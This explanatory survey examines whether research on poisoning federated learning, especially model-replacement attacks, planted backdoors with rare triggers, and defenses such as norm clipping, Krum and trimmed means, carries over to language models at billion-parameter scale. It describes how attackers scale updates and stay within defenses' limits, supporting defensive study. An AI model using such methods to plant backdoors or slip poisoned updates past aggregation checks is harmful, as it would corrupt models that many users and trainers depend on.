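# Whether federated poisoning results on small models hold at language-model scale

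## How federated training works and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's weights, so a dishonest party can send a change that corrupts the model everyone receives. Most of what researchers know about these attacks and the defenses against them comes from image and text models with ten million weights or fewer. People now use these findings as a guide to training language models thousands of times larger, but it is unclear how many of the findings hold at that scale.

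### One round of training

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A central server holds the shared model. The parties that train it are the clients, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights of the shared model.
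2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, usually for a few passes.
3. Each client sends back its update, the difference between its trained weights and the weights it received.
4. The server combines the updates with a formula, the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the shared model.

In federated averaging the aggregation rule is a weighted mean, in which clients with more data count for more:

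$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the shared weights at round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, and $n_k$ for the number of training samples that client holds. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, is a step size that is often 1. The sums run over the clients picked for round $t$.

Every client in a round of federated training starts from the same shared model, because averaging the weights of networks that started from different weights can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues tested this on two small digit-recognition models, each trained on a different slice of the data. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either model alone.

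Federated training can be cross-device or cross-silo. In the cross-device setting, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and a small fraction of them take part in each round. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are at most about a hundred organizations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

### What one malicious client can do

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, the server's learning rate is 1, and we follow a single weight whose current value is 1.0. Nine honest clients each send an update of +0.1. The tenth is malicious and wants the weight to end up at 3.0, so it sends +2.0. The server averages:

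(9 × 0.1 + 2.0) / 10 = 0.29

The weight moves to 1.29, far short of 3.0. Averaging has removed nine-tenths of the malicious change, and honest training in later rounds will gradually reduce what remains.

The attacker can counter the averaging by multiplying its update. If the malicious client sends +20 instead of +2.0, the average becomes (0.9 + 20) / 10 = 2.09, and the weight becomes 3.09. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, named this attack model replacement, because the attacker's model replaces the shared one in a single round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, call the multiplier a boost factor and define it as the total number of samples in the round divided by the product of $\eta$ and the attacker's own number of samples. For ten clients with equal numbers of samples and $\eta = 1$,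 the boost factor is 10. The attack works best late in training, when the honest updates are small and tend to cancel out.

An attacker who knows the honest updates can remove even the small overshoot. Sending 20 − 0.9 = 19.1 puts the weight at exactly 3.0. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version: if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum in which every client has some weight, one malicious client can make the result equal any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may send anything at all, whether through malice or malfunction.)

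### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, and the client then follows the training procedure correctly. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and sends a manipulated update directly, as in the example above. Model poisoning is stronger because the attacker can send updates that no data could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No poisoned sample can produce a gradient of 5, but a client that writes its own update can report one. However, putting bad data on a phone takes far less access than breaking into its software, so a data poisoner can plausibly reach more clients.

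Attacks also differ in purpose. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and researchers usually measure its success by the drop in accuracy. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The trigger can be artificial, such as a pattern of pixels added to a photograph, or something that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to finish certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choosing. A backdoored model behaves normally on all other inputs, so standard accuracy tests usually miss the backdoor.

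Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the percentage of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behavior. Some federated learning papers call this backdoor accuracy. The rate means little without a check on clean inputs, because if the attacker's chosen label is "bird", a model that labels everything "bird" would score 100%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured how often the models switched after the trigger, and how often they stayed in English when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking string.

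### Three ways to count an attacker's resources

Papers on poisoning measure the attacker's strength in different units, and treating these as interchangeable causes much confusion. The malicious client share is the fraction of clients the attacker controls. The poisoned count is the number of poisoned samples, and the poisoned share is the fraction of all training data that is poisoned.

If 1,000 clients hold 100 samples each, and an attacker controls ten of them and poisons 20 samples on each, the malicious client share is 1%, the poisoned count is 200, and the poisoned share is 200 out of 100,000, or 0.2%. If every honest client had ten times as much data, the poisoned share would drop to about 0.02%, while the poisoned count and the malicious client share would stay the same.

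A small share of clients can also hold a large share of the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a data-poisoning client to hold up to 100 times the average amount of data. Ten such clients with 10,000 poisoned samples each, alongside the original 990 honest clients, still make up 1% of the federation, but they hold just over half of the data. Because federated averaging weights updates by sample count, their updates would also get about half of the weight, unless the server caps how much data it credits to each client.

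With model poisoning, the poisoned count and poisoned share can stop being useful measures, since an attacker who writes an update by hand need not poison any samples. The attack then depends on how many malicious clients the server draws, and how often. If the server draws ten of 100 clients each round, a lone malicious client takes part in one round out of ten on average. Using the same numbers, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to have at least four in a round with 99% probability. An experiment that places four attackers in every round therefore assumes that the attacker controls a much larger share of all clients than "four out of ten" suggests.

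### The main families of defense

A robust aggregation rule limits how much a minority of malicious updates can change the shared model. The simplest defense is norm clipping, in which the server sets a maximum length $M$ and scales down any longer update, replacing $\Delta$ with $\Delta / \max(1, \lVert\Delta\rVert / M)$, and then averages as before. With a limit of 0.5 in the ten-client example, the malicious +20 shrinks to +0.5 and the weight moves by 0.14 rather than 2.09. Without the attacker it would have moved by about 0.1, so the attacker still has some influence, which can build up if they take part in many rounds.

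Per-coordinate rules treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value that the clients report for each weight. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a fixed fraction from each end and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues analyzed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). In the example, the median returns 0.1, and so does the trimmed mean if it drops at least one value from each end.

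Other rules judge each update as a whole. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects the one update closest to its neighbors. For $n$ clients of which up to $f$ are malicious, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the nearest $n - f - 2$ others and keeps the update with the lowest score. It leaves out the farthest updates because, if it counted them all, two malicious clients could defeat it. One would send a very distant update to shift the group's center, and the other would send an update at the new center. Krum's guarantee requires $n$ to exceed $2f + 2$.

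Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. They report an accuracy of 46.9% for Krum and 86.6% for plain averaging. Multi-Krum, which selects several updates and averages them, reached 86.2%. Practitioners have often preferred Multi-Krum for that reason, though nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

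Spectral filtering comes from statistics. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, discards those that lie suspiciously far out along it, and repeats until no direction has such outliers. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017) turned the method into a usable algorithm in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied it to federated updates in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues used filtering because the error that malicious clients can cause under the median or trimmed mean grows, in the worst case, with the dimension $d$, the number of values in an update. Filtering largely avoids this growth.

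All of these defenses face two difficulties. First, clients hold different data, so honest updates differ, sometimes by a lot, and a careful attacker can keep a malicious update within the normal range. Second, some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy by showing the server only the sum of their updates, which leaves the server no individual updates to sort, score or discard. This may be part of why robust rules remain rare in practice. Of 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, three listed a robust aggregation rule such as Krum among their features.

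### Language models: the necessary vocabulary

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The two models that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognize digits had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 2.7 million and a word predictor with 10 million. The language models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch were larger, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion.

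Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that uses a smaller dataset to adapt the model to a task, or to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

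*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with more than 400 models and concludes that, to make the best use of a given amount of computing power, model size and pretraining data should grow in equal proportion. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. A later recheck, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), explains that the ratio stays nearly constant because extra parameters and extra data reduce the model's error at almost the same rate. Developers can depart from this ratio. Souly and colleagues, for instance, also trained their two smallest model sizes on half and on twice the recommended amount of text.

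The rule matters for poisoning because it ties the size of the dataset to the size of the model. An attacker who must poison 0.1% of the training data needs 12 million tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 260 million for one with 13 billion parameters. When a fixed number of documents is enough, the poisoned share shrinks as the model grows. The 250 documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 420,000 tokens in all, are 0.0035% of the smaller model's training data and 0.00016% of the larger one's.

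Full fine-tuning changes every parameter of a model. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021), instead freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of them, called an adapter. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $q$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, typically 2 to 16 according to *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025). The largest matrices that Hu and colleagues adapted in GPT-3 are 12,288 by 12,288, so each has about 151 million values. At rank 8, the adapter for one of them has fewer than 200,000 values.

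LoRA suits federated fine-tuning well because clients often have modest hardware and sending updates takes a lot of bandwidth. It also makes a model's total parameter count a poor guide to the size of the updates clients send. A client that fully fine-tunes GPT-3 sends an update with 175 billion values. With LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of about 10,000, to some 17.5 million. That is less than twice the size of the word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked in 2018.

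## What the experiments on small models measured

### The backdoor experiments of 2018

Much of the later work on federated backdoors builds on two experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. One used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images divided unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The other trained a next-word predictor on a month of Reddit posts. Each of the 83,293 users was a client, with 247 posts on average, and the server selected 100 clients per round.

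To make the image model label certain cars as birds, the researchers chose features that already occurred in CIFAR-10: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a striped wall behind the car (12). Only the attacker had training images with these features. For each feature, they held back three images and measured backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them. In the text task, one trigger was "pasta from Astoria is", which the attacker wanted the model to complete with "delicious".

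In the single-round test, the server selected one malicious client for a single round, and training then continued for 95 more rounds. The client multiplied its update by 100, enough to replace the shared model. Backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. Data poisoning without the multiplication failed to plant the backdoor in this setting.

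The speed of the decline depended on the backdoor. The striped wall worked better than the green cars. Word backdoors with common trigger sentences faded sooner than those with rare ones, though even a fairly poor one lasted more than 20 rounds. The researchers suspected that honest clients overwrite a backdoor when their own data resembles the trigger. The server's settings probably mattered too. In the image task, the server applied only a tenth of the average update each round, so honest clients had less chance to overwrite the backdoor than under plain federated averaging.

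The word predictor was also unusual in that embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, made up 94% of its weights. Each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own posts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this to explain why the image backdoors weakened temporarily after the attack but the word backdoors did not. If few honest clients write the trigger words, the weights that matter most to the backdoor stay as the attacker set them.

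An attacker who controlled several clients could take part in more than one round. In the image task, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well by model replacement as one with 20% did by data poisoning. In the text task, 0.01% of the clients, or about eight people, were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would select one of those eight about once in 100 rounds, so this result depends on how much the attacker can achieve in a single round. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many clients data poisoning would need to match this result, with 400 (about 0.5%) in the introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in the results.

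How long a backdoor lasted in the word predictor also depended on when the researchers planted it. Backdoors from the earliest training rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted near convergence tended to last. Early in training, all clients' updates move the model toward the same common patterns, so the combined update is large and overwrites the backdoor.

The defenses of the time did poorly in these tests. Krum made the attack easier, because the attacker could submit a backdoored model close to the current one and have the server adopt it unchanged. Median aggregation lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. The attack still worked for some sentences against norm clipping with added noise when the attacker controlled 5% of the clients in a round.

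These experiments showed that one client can plant a backdoor in one round if the server averages whatever it receives. They give weaker evidence of how long backdoors last, because the main tests ended after 100 rounds and the image backdoors were tested on copies of three photographs.

### How researchers usually test defenses

To see how researchers evaluate defenses, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers that propose or study them. They name six pitfalls:

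- **Easy datasets.** In their abstract they put the share of papers that use only MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, at around 30%. Their paper-by-paper table gives a different picture: 35 of the 50 papers use MNIST, but only six use nothing else. About ten use any text data.
- **Similar clients.** Around 50% of the papers give every client data from the same distribution.
- **Slow training.** About 40% use FedSGD, in which each client sends the gradient from one batch of data instead of training for several passes.
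- **Limited settings.** Only 24% test the cross-device setting, with its thousands of clients.
- **Weak attacks.** About 40% rely on simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels.
- **Averages only.** Only 4% measure how well the model works for individual clients.

Khan and colleagues describe a malicious client share of 20% as a common benchmark, but they did not count client numbers or malicious shares across the 50 papers. They used 20% in most of their own tests, with 100 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 for a larger set of handwritten characters.

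In their tests, the effect of poisoning depended heavily on the dataset, how much clients' data differed, and the attack. With 20% malicious clients and the trimmed mean as the defense, an untargeted attack barely affected accuracy on MNIST but cut it by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy under the same attack was 80% when clients' data differed mildly and 59% when it differed strongly. FLDetector, a defense that predicts each client's next update and removes clients that depart from the prediction, had caught every malicious client on MNIST. When Khan and colleagues designed an attack specifically against it, FLDetector missed all of them in seven of eight MNIST settings.

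Easy datasets, similar clients and weak attacks make a defense look stronger than it is, but slow training makes attacks look stronger because it gives the attacker more rounds to work with. In one published MNIST test with FedSGD, an attack over 2,000 rounds lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds with federated averaging, and the same attack lowered that only to 96%. Assuming that 20% of clients are malicious also makes attacks look stronger if the federation is large. Khan and colleagues trained a small language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 342,477 users as clients and 50 drawn per round. The server used plain averaging. Their untargeted attack did serious damage at a 20% malicious share, which would mean more than 60,000 compromised devices, but had no effect below a few percent. They put the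 threshold at 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. This result supports critics who say that many papers assume unrealistically powerful attackers, but Khan and colleagues did not test backdoors in this experiment.

Benchmarks with many more combinations of attack and defense have used the same small models. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defenses, with two datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of difference between clients, for 2,040 settings in all. Every setting used either LeNet-5, a small 1990s network, on MNIST or the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

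Some results did not carry over even between the two image tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack "A Little Is Enough" shifts each weight by an amount small enough to pass as normal variation. Averaged over all the defenses, it reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the setting for the shift's size, which they think needs tuning by hand for each task. An attack that fails on a language model may also have failed only because nobody tuned it for that task.

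Zhang and colleagues also found that random noise, which Khan and colleagues call a naive attack, was among the most damaging attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 50.3% across all 17 defenses. Several of those defenses offer little protection against large, crude changes, while rules such as Krum and the median handle noise well. An attack that does well on average can therefore be a poor test of a good defense.

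Bagdasaryan and colleagues found data poisoning useless in a single round, but it can work well when the attacker takes part in every round, as all clients did in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. There, poisoning images with a pixel pattern gave an average attack success rate of 74.2% on CIFAR-10, against 57.3% for model replacement. Repetition probably made up for the weakness of each update, and some of the defenses probably caught the scaled updates that model replacement depends on.

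More recent attack papers still use small tasks. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 with 50 to 200 clients, 5% to 20% of them malicious. *XFED* (2026) tests malicious shares of 1% to 30% on MNIST and on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. One of its settings has 10,000 clients, with 1% drawn each round. Recent papers have increased the number of clients more readily than the size of the model.

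### The first tests on language models

*FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for simulating attacks and defenses, was an early attempt to close this gap. Most of its experiments used a small image classifier with ten clients, one of them malicious. Two used language models: BERT, a 2018 model often used to classify text, and Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters and generates text.

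Han and colleagues trained BERT across ten clients to sort newsgroup posts by topic. In each round, one malicious client attempted a model replacement backdoor. The server used Multi-Krum to keep five of the ten updates, which brought accuracy closer to its level without an attack. A drop in accuracy shows that the attack disturbed the model, but accuracy is a poor measure of a backdoor because it can recover while the backdoor remains.

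Seven clients trained Pythia-1B on biomedical questions and answers. In each round, one client was malicious and carried out an untargeted attack, which in most of the benchmark's experiments means replacing the model's weights with random values. The attack greatly increased the model's error on test data. Multi-Krum, which kept two of the seven updates, largely prevented this increase.

The Pythia experiment shows that Multi-Krum can remove a crude attack from a billion-parameter model when one client in seven is malicious. Han and colleagues tested no other defense, and at this size they did not try a backdoor or an attacker whose updates stay close to the honest ones. They left out defenses that use information from earlier rounds because storing past copies of a language model takes too much memory.

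In their smaller experiments, Multi-Krum worked well on the default image task, but when they used it with a small recurrent network trained on Shakespeare, the model stopped improving. They suggest that the defense, which selects only some of the updates, discarded ones that mattered early in training. A defense can therefore fail on text by preventing the model from learning, even if it stops the attack.

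Researchers have since tested larger federations of language models. *FedLNS* (2026) uses 200 clients, up to 80 of them malicious. Across that range, it reports test loss, perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) and the uncertainty of the model's outputs. These measure general damage and would not reveal a backdoor.

### Small experiments beside pretraining runs

Until recently there was little to compare these experiments with, because companies pretrained large language models in their own data centers. Two projects have now pretrained models over the internet on computers that belong to many different people. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants trained copies of the model and the system averaged their updates, much as in federated averaging. *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) describes a run in which each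 participant held only one section of the model, so the participants were not clients in the usual federated learning sense.

| Model | Parameters | Clients | Length of training | Training data | Starting point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 2.7 million | 100 in total, 10 per round | 100 rounds per attack test | 50,000 images | From scratch | Bagdasaryan and colleagues |
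| Word predictor | 10 million | 83,293 in total, 100 per round | Up to 10,000 rounds | About 20.6 million posts | From scratch | Bagdasaryan and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors in total | 40 days | 500 billion tokens | From scratch | *Agora* |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 70 in total, 16.9 per round on average | More than 3,600 rounds of 30 steps each | About 1.1 trillion tokens | From scratch | Lidin and colleagues |

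Covenant-72B was trained on far more data than the small models, and it has 7,200 times as many parameters as the word predictor and about 27,000 times as many as the image classifier. The number of clients per round is much closer. A malicious client in the image experiment was one of ten, and in Covenant-72B it would have been one of about 17.

The small models and the two large ones were all trained from scratch, but federated training of language models often starts from a pretrained model, as in the Pythia-1B experiment. Such a run may resemble the last rounds of the 2018 experiments more than the first, because the model has already learned the common patterns.

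### Which differences could change a conclusion

**Length of training.** A long pretraining run probably works against an attacker who appears only once, early on. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tracked their backdoor for 95 rounds after the attack, which would be less than 3% of the Covenant-72B run. A backdoor in that run would also have to survive much more honest training per round, because each honest participant processed about 11.8 million tokens between averages, whereas a typical Reddit client went through its 247 posts twice. However, an attacker who stays for the whole run gets more chances, and one who arrives near the end may not need the backdoor to last long. Later attacks such as Neurotoxin also try to make a backdoor last longer by changing weights that honest clients rarely update.

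Embeddings made up a large share of the word predictor's weights, which may have made its backdoors unusually durable. Covenant-72B represents each of its 262,208 tokens with 8,192 numbers, so its embeddings have about 2.1 billion weights, or 3% of the model. Backdoors should fade faster in Covenant-72B if they last mainly because honest clients seldom change the embeddings of rare words. The effect may not disappear, because few honest examples change a rare trigger's embeddings.

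More parameters could help the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that large networks have spare capacity to learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on their main task, and the worst-case error of some robust aggregation rules grows with the dimension of the updates. Neither argument establishes how large the effect would be in practice. Memory use is easier to predict. For a defense that relies on past rounds, Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to store the client updates from one MNIST run. At two bytes per value, a single uncompressed update to a 72-billion-parameter model would take 144 GB.

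The attacker in the green-car experiment had 27 distinct backdoor images, equal to about 0.05% of the training set. In a training set of a trillion tokens, 27 documents would be a tiny fraction. How much this protects the model depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the proportion of poisoned examples or by their number.

A phone in a large federation may train once in thousands of rounds, but a participant in an internet pretraining run can try to contribute to every round. That favors the attacker and makes plain data poisoning more plausible than the single-round result from 2018 suggests. But joining is more expensive, since Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. An attacker who wanted 20% of the places in an average round would need three or four machines with that many processors, and would also have to get their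 updates past the system's checks.

**Differences between clients.** The organizers of Covenant-72B assigned participants portions of a common body of web text, so honest updates should resemble each other more than those from phone users or hospitals do. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity would help defenses, since malicious updates are easier to spot when honest ones are similar. Hospitals or banks that fine-tune a language model on their own records would not have this advantage.

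## The view that poisoning weakens at realistic scale

Many poisoning experiments give the attacker a fifth of the clients or more. Some researchers think a real attacker would control only a tiny share of a large federation's clients, that the server would seldom select those clients, and that simple defenses would contain the damage when it did select them. Several of these researchers work at Google, which uses federated learning to train its phone keyboard, Gboard.

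### Why attackers would control few clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues start from the cost of an attack. In the leading attack papers they cite, the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, and in the defense papers up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at about $25 each. Renting a botnet (a network of hacked devices) or hiding malicious code in a popular app might be cheaper, but the attacker would still have to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the training software. People with that much access to phones could instead steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the company might reach a tenth of the clients or more, but would probably also control the server, and robust aggregation rules assume an honest server.

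For these reasons, Shejwalkar and colleagues set the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. For Gboard, that would be 1 million and 100,000 phones, respectively. They based the limits on surveys and on discussions among federated learning experts, not on records of real attacks, so the figures are informed guesses. A determined government could afford 100,000 phones at $25 each.

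Random selection weakens the attacker further. If a share $m$ of the clients is malicious and the server selects $n$ clients per round, a round includes $mn$ malicious clients on average, and the chance of at least one is about $1 - (1 - m)^n$. With $m$ = 0.01% and $n$ = 50, a malicious client takes part about once in 200 rounds.

### Small losses from untargeted poisoning

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this reasoning on FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 34,000 clients), CIFAR-10 (1,000 clients) and Purchase (5,000 clients). The server selected 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. The data poisoners trained on many mislabeled samples. The model poisoners trained the shared model to make more mistakes, then enlarged the resulting update as far as the aggregation rule allowed. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so they could multiply theirs by as much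 as $10^{20}$.

The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures differ in the results section, where the loss from model poisoning is about 2 percentage points rather than 10, and the loss from data poisoning is about 5 rather than 2. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is hard to interpret, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of one client.

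The way they measured damage also makes plain averaging look better than it is. They recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, yet they acknowledge that, under plain averaging, a single model poisoner stops all further learning as soon as the server selects it. The 73.4% is therefore probably the accuracy the model had reached before that happened. A developer with saved copies of the model could return to that point, but would need a defense before continuing training.

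Shejwalkar and colleagues note that production systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round. With 0.01% of clients malicious, about 40% of rounds of that size would include at least one attacker. Plain averaging would soon fail under these conditions, so the case for safety at realistic scale depends on simple defenses.

With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean as a defense, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. A longer test ran for 5,000 rounds, with model poisoning by 0.1% of clients, to see whether small effects would build up. Accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping.

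Norm clipping also takes much less computation than the alternatives. The server computes one length per update, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of complete updates, or about 12.5 million pairs per round for 5,000 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm clipping is enough for production systems and question the need for more elaborate rules.

Capping the size of each client's dataset may be enough to defend against data poisoning. The losses in the table come from malicious clients with huge datasets. On FEMNIST, each held 20,000 poisoned samples, while an honest client had about 20. When a malicious client's dataset could be at most 100 times the average size, data poisoning did negligible damage, even with 10% of clients malicious. The official training software can enforce such a cap on a data poisoner, but a model poisoner can ignore it.

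How much loss counts as "robust" is a matter of judgment. Elsewhere in the paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that untargeted attacks matter because a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a commercial product and hard to notice. A company that has never seen its model reach 85% would not know it had lost anything. By that standard, a loss of 2 to 5 points under plain averaging is significant.

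### Federations of a few institutions

In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious hospital is 10% of the clients, so the malicious share cannot be 0.01%. For these cross-silo federations, the argument that poisoning is weak depends on who the clients are. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions that each gather data from many users, some of whom submit poisoned data. The poisoned data did negligible damage even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread across the institutions or concentrated in a few.

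They did not test model poisoning in this setting because they consider it impractical. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital and keep access throughout training, and an institution that attacked its partners would breach its contract and might face prosecution. They add that a plausible attack would need either a hacker or several institutions willing to collude. *XFED* describes an attack whose malicious clients do not coordinate, so it needs no collusion. Contracts and professional security still make an attack less likely, but the experiments with 0.01% of clients don't show how much damage one malicious institution could do.

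### Backdoors at small malicious shares

The evidence so far concerns only untargeted poisoning, which has to overcome what honest clients teach the model about ordinary inputs. A backdoor affects only a few inputs, and honest clients may have no data that contradicts it. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that earlier researchers had planted backdoors by flipping labels, despite state-of-the-art defenses, whereas label flipping did not reduce general accuracy even without a defense.

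Sun and colleagues had already made a similar argument about backdoors in 2019. They expected a realistic phone federation to have at least ten million clients, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. Their experiment was much smaller, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people and 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s. They tested the attack with 3.3% of clients malicious, or about one attacker in every round, and with 0.33%, or one attacker every ten rounds. The backdoor worked less well once the share of malicious clients fell below 1%.

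Norm clipping helped considerably, even though the attacker knew the limit and stayed within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on normal accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the clipped updates weakened the backdoor. Sun and colleagues cautioned that a better attack might exist, especially for someone who could plan over many rounds.

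Their honest clients also had correctly labeled 7s of the kind the attacker was targeting, which helped to repair the model. In language, by contrast, an attacker can choose from many triggers that honest clients almost never write. Bagdasaryan and colleagues backdoored the word predictor with only 0.01% of the clients, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues treat as the realistic limit for model poisoning. A backdoor can therefore succeed even when very few clients are malicious, if the server has no defense and the trigger is rare.

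### Testing attacks under less convenient conditions

Chen and colleagues make the most recent case that research exaggerates the danger. They describe three gaps between research and practice:

- **Powerful attackers.** Researchers often assume that malicious clients take part in every round, make up 20% to 50% of the federation, or see honest clients' updates before sending their own. In practice, waiting for other clients' updates could make an attacker miss the deadline for the round.
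- **Uniform clients.** Simulated clients often have similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections.
- **Incomplete measurements.** Researchers often report a backdoor's success rate only in the last round. The rate can swing widely between rounds, and an attack that also ruins normal accuracy is easy to notice.

They also argue that practical attackers should not multiply their updates, because the server could often see that an update is oversized. Researchers often assume that platforms use secure aggregation, which would hide this from the server, but more than half of the industrial platforms in the survey do not offer it.

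Their calculation that an attacker needs 71 of 100 clients to have four in nearly every round is a fair criticism of experiments that fix the number of attackers. But they underestimate the chance of a sustained attack. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, when the server selects a tenth of the clients each round. That is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients needs only one of them to be selected each round. The chance of that is about 67% for a single round and 13% for five given rounds in a row. Over 500 rounds, such an attacker would have many five-round streaks.

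Chen and colleagues used 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and selected ten per round. They ran up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets, two each of images, text and tabular records. For the text tasks, TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT, sorted news articles by topic and judged whether film reviews were positive. The server used plain averaging with no defense. Clients were alike in the "ideal" condition, while in the "practical" one their data differed, slower devices trained less, and some updates never arrived. The researchers averaged each attack's success rate over the last tenth of the rounds.

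Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to complete success on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the attack and the data:

- **Tabular data.** On Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, an attack called EdgeCase stayed effective. Three others, including model replacement and Neurotoxin, did much worse. On Purchase, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients had a high success rate at one malicious share, but normal accuracy collapsed at the same point.
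- **Images.** On CIFAR-10, several attacks still had high success rates, but some varied widely from round to round.
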